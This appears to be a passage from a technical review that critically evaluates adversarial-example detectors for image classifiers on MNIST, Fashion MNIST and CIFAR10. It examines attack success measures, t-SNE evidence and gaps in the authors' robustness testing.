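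An older experiment, reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), comes closer to a direct test. It used fooling images, which are abstract patterns, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that a classifier assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. The experimenters put these images in a new class, retrained the network, evolved new images against it and repeated the process. On MNIST, they began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each further round. After 15 rounds, the new class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images with confidence scores of 99.99%.

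On ImageNet, a collection of natural photographs in 1,000 classes, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class reduced the median confidence that evolved images could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had apparently learned the style of the generator, because it also labelled as fooling images 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. A detector trained only on MIM images could likewise learn the marks of MIM, and training would stop once no more MIM images passed, even if the detector still missed other attacks.

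The comparison is limited in ways that favour the VAE. Fooling images can lie anywhere in image space, while an adversarial example must stay within a set distance of a benign image. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* also suggests that a model of the inputs' probability might resist better than a classifier, because it could assign strange images a low probability. A VAE is such a model. The MNIST result still refutes the general principle that accumulating failures in a finite network must exhaust them.

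In their 2020 follow-up, Joe and colleagues dropped the claim that training would reach a final round. They trained the cluster-separation detector for a fixed 50 epochs on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR10, generating new attacks for each batch. After training, untargeted PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget as in training still had an ASR-1 of 0.40 on CIFAR10.

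## What the two-latent-space detector achieved in its authors' tests

Before building the detector, Joe and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial images with wrong labels, and it reached 98% accuracy on real MNIST digits. In that training set, a picture that looks like a 7 always has some other label. A network that relied on visible shape would learn that such pictures are never 7s, and it would score close to zero on real digits, well below the 10% expected from guessing. On Fashion MNIST5, where guessing gives 20%, the classifier reached 53% when trained on images from FGSM attacks, 71% with PGD and 78% with MIM or CW. Joe and colleagues chose the five garments in that dataset to have few visible features in common, leaving out pullovers and ankle boots.

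### Shared features or a shared distribution

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found the same effect independently and on harder images. They also defined it more exactly. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. The feature is useful if

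$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Joe and colleagues' vulnerable features correspond roughly to non-robust features, although they define theirs in a latent space.

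Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. In one version they chose the labels at random, so a new classifier trained on these images could learn almost nothing from their visible features. In the other they applied a fixed rule, such as relabelling every image of class 1 as class 2, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class.

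| Training images | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The percentages are accuracies on unaltered test images. The fixed rule is the closer match to the MNIST experiment, in which visible shape is also misleading, but the MNIST classifier did far better. This may be entirely because MNIST is an easier dataset, or some training images may have contained faint but visible strokes of the wrong digit. Joe and colleagues limited FGSM, PGD and MIM to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST, but CW has no such limit, and the CW attacks had to evade a discriminator in each of 30 rounds. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that such visible features could account for only a small amount of accuracy in their random-label experiment. Joe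 and colleagues report no such measurement.

Even without leakage, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is no better evidence of a common latent distribution than the MNIST experiment. Usefulness is an average correlation between a feature and a label, so it does not determine how the feature's values spread around their averages, or whether real 3s and adversarial 3s have different values.

Some adversarial examples may not contain useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other models and cannot be used to train a new classifier to recognise real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, because they exploit the classifier's decision boundary without adding or removing features of the data. An encoder that has learned the vulnerable features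 of a 3 would not necessarily recognise a bug that makes a 7 pass as a 3.

### Attacks from a substitute classifier

In the detector's first test, the attacker knew the training data but not the defence, and used transfer attacks from an ordinary classifier. For comparison, Joe and colleagues ran the same test on a detector that Gong, Wang and Ku proposed in 2017, which is an auxiliary classifier trained to tell adversarial images from benign ones. Each cell below gives the AUC of the two-latent-space detector first and that of the auxiliary classifier second.

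| Attack on the substitute | MNIST, trained on MIM | MNIST, trained on CW | Fashion MNIST5, trained on MIM | Fashion MNIST5, trained on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| PGD | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| MIM | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| CW | 0.97 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

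The two-latent-space detector has an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 for the auxiliary classifier, but nearly all of the difference comes from the models trained on MIM. When both detectors train on CW images, the two-latent-space detector is never more than 0.03 ahead. When both train on MIM, the auxiliary classifier has an AUC of only 0.64 on CW images, while the two-latent-space detector still reaches 0.96 or 0.97. The two-latent-space detector has evidently learned something more general than the features of MIM, which is the best evidence in the paper that different attacks have something detectable in common.

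It is less clear that the two latent spaces explain the result. The two-latent-space detector trains over repeated rounds on adaptive attacks, which target the detector itself, whereas Gong and colleagues' method trains without them. A fair control would put the auxiliary classifier through the same rounds, but the paper doesn't include one.

The test is also easy. Every real MNIST digit has a black border, and an attack that shifts pixels by 0.3 or 0.4 will usually turn parts of the border grey. A rule that rejected any image with a grey border would probably have a high AUC against FGSM, PGD and MIM too. Using transferred attacks also favours the detector. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on adversarial images made for a standard ResNet-50 network, and found that the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by such images. This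 suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features. A transferred attack is therefore likely to rely on the shared features that the vulnerable head learns, and unlikely to be a bug.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call resistance to attackers unaware of the defence a bare minimum that gives no information about resistance to later attacks. A high AUC also does not guarantee a low error rate at a usable threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) compares the robustness claims of 14 detectors but leaves out defences that report only an AUC, because an AUC gives no useful bound on the errors an attacker can cause.

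### What the t-SNE plot can show

Joe and colleagues attribute the black-box results to the separation of the latent distributions. To support this, they plot the codes from the VAE for 3s using t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. The robust codes of real 3s and the vulnerable codes of adversarial 3s form clearly separate groups.

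The detector compares the vulnerable codes of incoming images with those of real 3s, so those are the two groups that need to be separate. The plot oddly compares robust codes with vulnerable ones, which the detector never does. The training loss also pulls both plotted groups towards the same Gaussian, N(0, I), so they should overlap almost completely if they share one set of coordinates and training worked as intended. A clear gap means that the codes did not match that Gaussian, that the plot combines the two heads in some way the paper does not explain, or that t-SNE has exaggerated a small difference.

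The last possibility is real. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that strongly and very weakly separated datasets can produce identical t-SNE plots. The method works with the relative similarity of point j to point i,

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where d is the distance between two points and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so nothing changes. Suppose points within a cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes these 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost vanished, but t-SNE draws the same plot.

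This extreme case does not apply directly to the detector. Bergam and colleagues let the number of dimensions grow with the number of points, but hundreds of points cannot all be nearly equally far apart in an eight-dimensional code. Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs that t-SNE preserves well-separated clusters. The plot is therefore compatible with a real separation but does not measure it. A histogram of the detector's own score for real and adversarial 3s would have been more informative.

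Bergam and colleagues also show that t-SNE cannot depict extreme outliers and often draws them inside the main clusters. Outliers matter most in a security test, because an attacker needs only one image whose code falls on the benign side. A plot of attacks the detector has already learned to separate does not show whether such an image exists.

### White-box attacks and the definition of success

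The defence reduces accuracy on benign images only slightly. On MNIST the detector labels 97% or 98% of them correctly, depending on the training attack, and on Fashion MNIST5 98%, compared with 99% for undefended classifiers. On the 2,028 cat and dog faces its accuracy is 96%, also compared with 99%. That dataset is small enough for chance to affect the result. If 400 images were set aside for testing, an accuracy of 96% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Joe and colleagues do not report how many benign images the detector rejects, so we cannot tell from the accuracies how often the complete system would give a usable answer.

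The white-box attackers know the detector and add the evasion term l_pass to their loss. Joe and colleagues list three conditions for success when an adversarial image x_a receives the label ŷ:

- The image must look less vulnerable than the average benign image of that class: $P_v^{\hat y}(x_a)<\mathbb{E}[P_v^{\hat y}(x_b)]$.
- It must also look more robust than the average benign image: $P_r^{\hat y}(x_a)>\mathbb{E}[P_r^{\hat y}(x_b)]$.
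- It must keep the meaning of the original.

They calculated their published success ratios using only the two numerical conditions. By that measure, CW succeeded on about 30% of MNIST images and 19% of Fashion MNIST5 images.

| Dataset and training attack | CW success ratio | Mean distortion as published | ℓ2 norm on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MIM | 0.32 | 45.08 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, CW | 0.28 | 48.25 | 5.30 |
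| Fashion MNIST5, MIM | 0.18 | 43.34 | 4.76 |
| Fashion MNIST5, CW | 0.19 | 37.66 | 4.14 |

Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the same attack used to train it tends to overestimate its robustness. That does not seem to have happened here, since CW was about as successful against the models trained on MIM as against those trained on CW.

Both numerical conditions are stricter than the detector. The detector rejects an image if its vulnerable density is far above the benign values, so any sensible threshold lies above the benign mean. An adversarial image slightly above the mean would pass a real detector, but Joe and colleagues count it as a failure. They don't report how many benign images also exceed the mean, which determines how much this matters. If the logarithm of the density follows a bell curve, 31% of benign images exceed the mean when the standard deviation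 is 1, but only 2% do when it is 4. The attacks may therefore have been tested at a false positive rate of a few per cent or at one too high for any service to tolerate.

The defence has no equivalent of the condition on the robust code. It uses robust densities only to find the most probable class, and it does not reject an image for having a low best density. An image with the wrong label, an unsuspicious vulnerable code and a robust density slightly below average therefore defeats the defence but still counts as a failed attack.

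Most benign images would also fail this condition. The paper does not report the share, but it can be estimated by assuming that the robust codes of benign images follow N(0, I), as the KL term encourages. For codes of J dimensions, the average density is then 2^(−J/2) times the density at the origin. With eight dimensions, a code's density exceeds this average only if its squared length is below 5.5, while the typical squared length is 8. About 30% of benign images would meet the condition in that case, and only about 3% would with the 64 dimensions of the cat and dog model.

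This casts doubt on how Joe and colleagues interpret their cat and dog results. They suggest that attacks rarely succeeded, even with large budgets, because the faces have more delicate semantic features, which are harder for an attacker to imitate. A simpler explanation is that about 97% of real cat and dog images would also have failed the condition. The attack also got almost no information about the detector here, because the densities in l_pass are vanishingly small in 64 dimensions.

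The attack's objective does not include the condition on the robust code. The attacks are untargeted, so any change that produces a wrong label is enough. One way to do this is to push the image's robust code away from the origin in the correct class's VAE, which does not make the image a more convincing member of the wrong class.

If Joe and colleagues had counted every accepted error at a realistic threshold, the same adversarial images would have produced at least as many successes, and perhaps many more. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) uses a clearer measure, which resembles ASR-p but counts targeted attacks. The paper treats a false positive rate of 5% as usual and 50% as an extreme upper limit. In their 2020 paper, Joe and colleagues set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1% and dropped the condition on average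 robustness.

### How large the distortions were

The published distortions look alarming beside the budgets common in the literature, partly because of the unit. Joe and colleagues divide the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels and use brightness values from 0 to 255, which gives the root-mean-square change per pixel. On MNIST the two models average 46.66, and on the 0–1 scale this becomes

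$$\frac{46.66}{255}\times\sqrt{784}=0.183\times 28\approx 5.1.$$

The Fashion MNIST5 average of 40.5 becomes 4.4 in the same way.

An ℓ2 norm of 5.1 is still large, equivalent to turning 26 pixels from black to white. Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the average successful attack moved the image more than half that distance. If CW had found the smallest perturbations that work, their size would be good evidence of robustness.

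The attack settings make that doubtful. The margin κ was 200 in the white-box tests, 3 in the black-box tests and 0 during training. The paper does not define the raw scores that the margin applies to. If they are the logarithms of the robust densities, a margin of 200 means that the squared length of the code in the correct class must exceed that in the wrong class by 400. The attacker would then have to push the correct class's code at least 20 units from the origin, when codes normally lie about 3 units from it. A much smaller change might have been enough to alter the label. Joe and colleagues may have chosen the high margin to help the attack meet their strict conditions, but it also increases the distortion, and an attack that cannot reach the margin may miss easier successes.

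The success ratios show one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, because CW has no limit on distortion and still falls far short of 100%. Such an attack could succeed by substituting a real image of another class, as long as that image met the two numerical conditions. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion instead of the success ratio. A ratio of 0.30 means that the search failed on 70% of the images, and the mean distortion does not show how much distortion those images would have needed.

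Joe and colleagues also plot attack success against the ℓ∞ budget. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST5, success rises with the budget for every attack except FGSM, but more slowly than it does against Gong and colleagues' detector. That detector, an auxiliary classifier, is a weak baseline, since Joe and colleagues themselves say it has no robustness to adaptive white-box attacks. The other white-box baseline, a training method called reverse cross-entropy, was no stronger. Joe and colleagues corrected errors in its published evaluation and broke the defence, which one of its inventors confirmed. They did not compare their design with ordinary adversarial training, which would have shown whether the two latent spaces add anything to training on attacks.

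### When an attack changes the meaning

The paper's main claim is that adversarial inputs cannot get past the detector without changing their meaning, and the evidence for it is a set of pictures. On MNIST, strokes appear and disappear instead of the expected scattered noise. Sneakers become sandals of a similar shape. Attacked images of cats gain the big noses and long snouts of dogs, while those of dogs gain flat noses and Y-shaped mouths, with the brightness of the fur and the angle of the face largely unchanged. Under the CW attack, the images change less visibly with the two weaker defences.

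The principle is sound, because if an attacker has turned a 7 into something that any person would call a 3, a system that answers "3" is correct. In the pictures, the attack tends to add strokes even though its budget also allows noise, which suggests that the encoder's robust code responds to shape. Ilyas and colleagues refer to a similar observation, that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary classifiers.

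But the attack budget in these pictures is so large that changes of meaning are hardly surprising. Joe and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion MNIST5, as they did in training with MIM. Every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues point out that a classifier that must answer can then do no better than guess. A detector can avoid this limit by rejecting the grey image.

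MIM tries to maximise the loss within the perturbation budget rather than find the smallest change that succeeds. Its 1,200 steps of size 0.001 are more than enough to move a pixel by the full 0.5. An image whose meaning changed at a budget of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the attack had to change its meaning, because a smaller perturbation might have succeeded and left the digit legible. The cat and dog images, at a budget of 0.3, are more persuasive, but they come from the dataset with the least reliable success count.

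People must also judge whether a picture's meaning has changed, but Joe and colleagues report no study in which people labelled the images. They concede that a person might misread many of the pictures even at small budgets, and their figures start at 0.2. They also do not count how many of the successful attacks changed the meaning, which makes the defence look weaker. If half of the CW successes on MNIST had become other digits, the success ratio under their conditions should be 0.15 instead of 0.30. The strict numerical conditions bias the ratio in the opposite direction, and the paper does not show which effect is larger.

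Images that fall between two digits are even harder to judge. If someone sees half a 7 and half a 3, neither label is clearly right. A detector should reject such an image, so a confident "3" is an error even though the original 7 is no longer clear. Under Joe and colleagues' rule, this case would probably count as a failed attack.

The claim is hard to refute without a fixed budget or independent judges, because a defender can say that any successful attack changed the image's meaning. Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model for this reason. A workable test would fix the ℓ∞ budget at, say, 0.3, where people can often still recognise an MNIST digit. It would then show every misclassified image that the detector accepted to people who have not seen the original, and count the images to which they give the original label.

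No independent replication of the detector, and no published attack on it by another group, appears to exist. This is not unusual, as Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones. Rebuilding a defence is also slow, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences from the 2018 conference as attacking them. Anyone who rebuilt this detector could easily improve the attack by increasing the squared length of the vulnerable code directly. The squared length ranks images in exactly the reverse order of the Gaussian density, but its gradient does not vanish, so this attack would avoid the main weakness of l_pass.

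## Separating benign and adversarial clusters without a decoder

In 2020, Joe and colleagues replaced the two-latent-space detector with a simpler design, the cluster-separation detector. It still aims to place the codes of benign and adversarial images in different regions, but it has no decoder, no random sampling and no separate network for each class. A single encoder H, built like an ordinary image classifier, maps each image to one code. The distances from that code to a set of fixed points determine both the image's label and whether the detector rejects it.

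### Where adversarial codes fall

The design came out of an experiment on MNIST. Joe and colleagues trained an encoder with ten-dimensional codes and gave each digit a centre, with a 1 in that digit's position and 0 everywhere else. Training moved each image's code towards the centre of its class, and the predicted label was the class with the nearest centre. They then ran targeted PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, each of which reduced the distance between an image's code and the centre of a chosen wrong class.

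In t-SNE plots, the adversarial images aimed at one class formed clusters of their own, which overlapped the benign cluster of that class. This surprised Joe and colleagues, since the original images came from all the other digits and looked nothing alike. They found similar overlaps in an undefended classifier and in three published detectors. They concluded that a detector that relies on distances between codes cannot work while the clusters overlap. They also concluded that if adversarial codes form clusters, training should be able to move those clusters elsewhere.

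Much of the overlap was inevitable in the MNIST encoder, because the attack was designed only to move images close to the wrong centre. Moving the clusters is also harder than it looks in the plots, because an attacker computes new perturbations for the retrained encoder. The detector will then face different images from the ones that training moved, so it has to be exposed to new attacks throughout training.

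### Fixed centres and one distance

For k classes, the encoder outputs codes of length kl, and each class has its own block of l positions. The centre μ_y of class y has the constant M at every position in its block and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, l = 2 and M = 3, the centres of classes 0, 1 and 2 are (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3). The centres do not change during training.

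Joe and colleagues model the codes as a mixture of Gaussians with these centres and unit variance in every dimension. The density of a code under class y is then proportional to exp(−½‖H(x) − μ_y‖²), so the most probable class is the one with the nearest centre:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\|H(x)-\mu_y\|_2,\qquad\text{reject if }\ \|H(x)-\mu_{\hat y}\|_2>\tau_{\hat y}.$$

Each class has its own threshold τ, chosen so that the detector wrongly rejects 1% of that class's benign images.

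During training, adversarial images get an extra centre at the origin. At test time, the detector measures distances only to the benign centres, so it rejects an image if its latent code is far from its predicted class's centre, whether or not the code is near the origin. The origin is √l·M from every class centre, which is closer than the √(2l)·M between two class centres. In the example, these distances are 4.24 and 6.

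The 2023 survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an earlier detector that also separates adversarial images, by adding an extra output class to a classifier and training the classifier to put them in it. Joe and colleagues attribute the failure of such detectors to the way classifiers compute probabilities. Because a classifier only compares classes with each other, it can be confident about an image that fits one class poorly and the others even worse, a weakness that a distance threshold removes.

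Joe and colleagues call their method likelihood-based, but the score measures the likelihood of the latent code, not of the image, and adding a threshold does not change this. Any image that the encoder maps to a class centre gets the highest possible density, however strange it is.

Using a single distance also makes the detector easier to test. An attacker who gets an input close enough to a wrong centre both changes its label and gets it accepted, so the attacker doesn't need to tune a weight between the two aims, unlike with l_pass in 2019.

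### Training in two phases

For each batch of training images, the first phase attacks the current encoder with PGD. Each step moves the image's code towards the nearest wrong-class centre. The attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01 within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 on MNIST, and 20 steps of size 0.007 within a bound of 0.03 on CIFAR10. It succeeds if the code ends up within the threshold of a wrong class. Otherwise it fails, even if the code is no longer within the threshold of its original class.

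The second phase gives the attacked images labels and updates the encoder:

- Successful attacks get the adversarial label, so training pulls their codes towards the origin. These are the images that would have passed the detector, and their codes lie inside benign clusters that they need to leave.
- Failed attacks keep the label of the original image. Their codes are scattered and close to no wrong centre, so Joe and colleagues expected them to interfere with forming an adversarial cluster. Pulling them back to their own class also limits how far a small perturbation can move a code.

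Suppose all thresholds are 1 in the three-class example, and the attacker starts from an image of class 0. An attack that reaches (0.2, 0.1, 2.6, 2.8, 0, 0) is 0.5 from the centre of class 1, so it succeeds, and its new target is the origin. An attack that stops at (1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 0, 0) is 2.9 from that centre. The detector labels it class 1 but rejects it, so it counts as a failure, and its target is the centre of class 0.

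Writing D for the benign images, S for the successful attacks and F for the failed ones, and leaving out a constant, the objective to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}e^{-\frac12\|H(x)\|^2}+\frac{1}{|F\cup D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F\cup D}e^{-\frac12\|H(x)-\mu_y\|^2}.$$

The two averages keep a few successful attacks from being outweighed by the other images. If five attacks succeed in a batch of 100 benign and 100 attacked images, each successfully attacked image carries as much weight as 39 of the others.

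Training with the formula as written would work poorly because it adds densities instead of their logarithms. The gradient on a code at distance d from its target would be proportional to d·exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 but 0.00000009 at a distance of 6, so the codes furthest from their targets would barely move. Joe and colleagues describe the objective as minimising distances, and the loss in their first experiment does this, so their program probably minimised distances here too.

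Under the relabelling rule, the adversarial cluster is only a temporary target for attacked images. Suppose training has moved an adversarial image to the origin, and the next attack on the same original image gets no further than the origin. The detector now rejects the result, so the attack counts as a failure and the attacked image's new target is the original class. If training stopped every attack from succeeding, all attacked images would keep their original labels, and the procedure would be ordinary adversarial training with a distance loss.

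### Results against adaptive PGD

Joe and colleagues tested the detector with adaptive PGD attacks of 1,000 steps, tried three to eight step sizes, and reported the worst result. The most informative comparison is with an ablated version of the detector that has the same encoder design and distance threshold but no adversarial cluster, because all attacked images keep their original labels in training.

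Joe and colleagues also tested two adversarially trained classifiers: Mądry and colleagues' model and TRADES, a 2019 method that trades accuracy on benign images against stable predictions under perturbation. Neither is a detector, so they made both reject images whose predicted class had a low probability. The table gives each model's ASR-1 under untargeted attacks; a lower value is better.

| Dataset and budget | Cluster separation | Ablation | Mądry | TRADES |
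|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 = 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 = 15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, ℓ0 = 25 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ = 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ = 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ2 = 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
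| CIFAR10, ℓ1 = 50 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ0 = 20 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim concerns each model's worst case. The worst ASR-1 on MNIST is 0.51 for the cluster-separation detector and 0.85 for the ablation, rising to 0.72 and 0.94 on CIFAR10. Both adversarially trained classifiers have worst cases between 0.94 and 0.99, and a Gaussian mixture VAE in the same tests reaches 0.95 on MNIST and 1.00 on CIFAR10.

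At the budgets used in training, the detector has little or no advantage over adversarial training. On CIFAR10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, it and TRADES both have an ASR-1 of 0.40. Under targeted attacks with the same budget, the adversarially trained classifiers did better, with 0.11 for TRADES and 0.15 for Mądry and colleagues' model, compared with 0.19 for the detector. The detector does better at larger ℓ∞ budgets and, on CIFAR10, under other norms. This advantage would be useful if it is real, because an attacker need not stay within the training budget.

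Adversarial training scores higher than cluster separation on the averaged AUC, which Joe and colleagues call EROC. For the untargeted attack at 0.03, the averaged AUC is 0.91 for TRADES, 0.89 for Mądry and colleagues' model and 0.69 for cluster separation. ASR-1 is the better measure for a service that can reject only 1% of benign images. But given its higher AUC, TRADES might outperform cluster separation if the service could reject more.

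Published figures at other thresholds cover only the larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. At that budget, a stricter threshold that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 10% lowers the attack success ratio from 0.82 to 0.72 for TRADES and from 0.61 to 0.56 for cluster separation. TRADES improves more, but attacks still succeed more often against it than against cluster separation.

The AUC also directly measures how well the detector separates benign and attacked images. On CIFAR10, it falls to 0.42 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 and is 0.32 with an ℓ1 budget of 50. Values below 0.5 mean attacked images usually lie closer to a class centre than benign ones do. Joe and colleagues don't specify whether the AUC includes attacked images that kept the correct label. If it does, some of the attacked images near a centre are harmless. Whatever effect training had on the attacks it used, it did not keep stronger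 ones out of the benign clusters.

### Attacks missing from the worst case

Joe and colleagues calculated the worst case from PGD attacks only. They also ran CW and MIM attacks but reported those results in a separate table, at other false positive rates. The following MNIST results all use a 2% false positive rate, so they are comparable.

| Untargeted attack on MNIST | Cluster separation | Ablation | TRADES | Undefended classifier |
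|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 = 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| CW, ℓ2 = 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| MIM, ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ℓ0 = 25 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Under CW, the cluster-separation detector does no better than a classifier without a defence, and the ablation is more than three times as robust. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that CW is stronger than PGD here, but cite an AUC of 0.93 as a sign that the detector still works. An attacker can have a high success ratio even when the AUC is high, as happened with the undefended MNIST classifier.

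The CW result contradicts the headline worst-case figure of 0.51 on MNIST. An attack that passes at a 2% false positive rate also passes at 1%, where the thresholds are looser. Even after allowing for the few additional benign images that the looser thresholds accept, the ASR-1 under CW must be at least 0.56.

It is still lower than the ablation's 0.85, but that comparison depends on a single budget, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Excluding that budget and the deliberately excessive ones discussed below, the highest published success ratio on MNIST is 0.21 against the ablation and 0.57 against the cluster-separation detector. A fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 is no more natural a test than a budget of 25 freely chosen pixels, so whether the adversarial cluster helps on MNIST depends on which attacks the defender expects.

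The evidence is more consistent on CIFAR10. The cluster-separation detector beats the ablation in all ten PGD tests, targeted and untargeted. For CW with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, ASR-2 is 0.46 with the detector, compared with 0.69 for the ablation and 0.59 for TRADES. These results deserve more weight than those on MNIST because CIFAR10 is the harder dataset.

### Checks for obfuscated gradients

PGD and CW are both gradient-based attacks, and both had an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 on MNIST. CW succeeded eleven times as often as PGD against the cluster-separation detector, but the two tied against the ablation. PGD must therefore have missed most of the adversarial examples that existed for the cluster-separation detector. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, MIM likewise beat PGD against this detector but did worse than PGD against the ablation and TRADES.

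The position of the adversarial centre may explain this. An attack on an image of class 0 might try to move its code closer to class 1. In the three-class example, moving the code from the centre of class 0 to the origin reduces its distance to class 1 from 6 to 4.24. PGD can easily find this improvement because training has taught the encoder to send attacked images to the origin. But the detector rejects images there, and the attack may find no small change that brings them closer to class 1. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is consistent with the ablation, which has no adversarial centre and shows no such gap between the attacks.

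Joe and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients in several ways and concluded that the detector did not rely on them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0, which lets the attack change the image completely, PGD's ASR-5 was 0.99 on MNIST and 1.00 on CIFAR10. The single-step FGSM attack did worse than PGD, as expected when gradients are not obfuscated. PGD's results had also settled by the final step, but this would also happen if the attack were stuck at its starting point.

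The remaining check was that black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. None did, but two of the three black-box attacks were too weak for this to mean much. Against the undefended classifiers, the boundary attack never succeeded on MNIST, and its ASR-1 on CIFAR10 was at most 0.02, compared with 1.00 for PGD. Transfer attacks were almost as weak on MNIST, with an ASR-1 of 0.01. The boundary attack ends near the border between two classes, where a detector readily rejects the image. To test a detector, it would have to treat a rejected image as a failure and keep searching.

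NES was a fairer test because it succeeded against undefended classifiers 60% to 100% of the time. Against the cluster-separation detector on CIFAR10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, its ASR-1 was 0.43, compared with 0.61 for PGD. This is reassuring, but NES estimates a gradient, so it could get stuck in the same places as PGD.

The detector's evaluation was careful by the standards of 2020. It included direct attacks on the detector and reported how often they succeeded, which is the main requirement in *Learning to Verify* (2026). That paper also recommends a diverse set of attacks to distinguish robustness from failed optimisation, and on MNIST the few additional attacks were enough to overturn the PGD ranking. Such gaps were common, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

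### Separation and adversarial training

On CIFAR10, the full training procedure clearly gives better detection than the ablated version, at least against the attacks Joe and colleagues tried. They interpret this as evidence that separating the clusters improves detection, but the ablation removes more than the adversarial cluster.

The full version averages successful attacks separately and gives them half the weight in the objective. The ablation has no images labelled adversarial, so it appears to lose this extra weight too. Concentrating on attacks that currently work might improve robustness even if those images kept their original labels. Joe and colleagues do not report an ablation with the same weighting, which would show how much the adversarial cluster contributes.

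The cluster also makes the task easier, because the cluster-separation detector only has to move a successful attack out of the wrong class, whereas adversarial training requires the encoder to recover the original class from a perturbed image. But on CIFAR10 the detector's accuracy on benign images is 84%, compared with 87% for the ablation, so some of the extra robustness may come from giving up accuracy.

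Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, give a reason to expect the easier task to help. They trained CIFAR10 classifiers with four methods of adversarial training, including TRADES and that of Mądry and colleagues, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four classifiers withstood the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of adversarial images defeated every method. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the methods' shared requirement that an adversarial image belong to the same class as its original. If some images cannot meet that requirement, a detector that can reject them should have an advantage.

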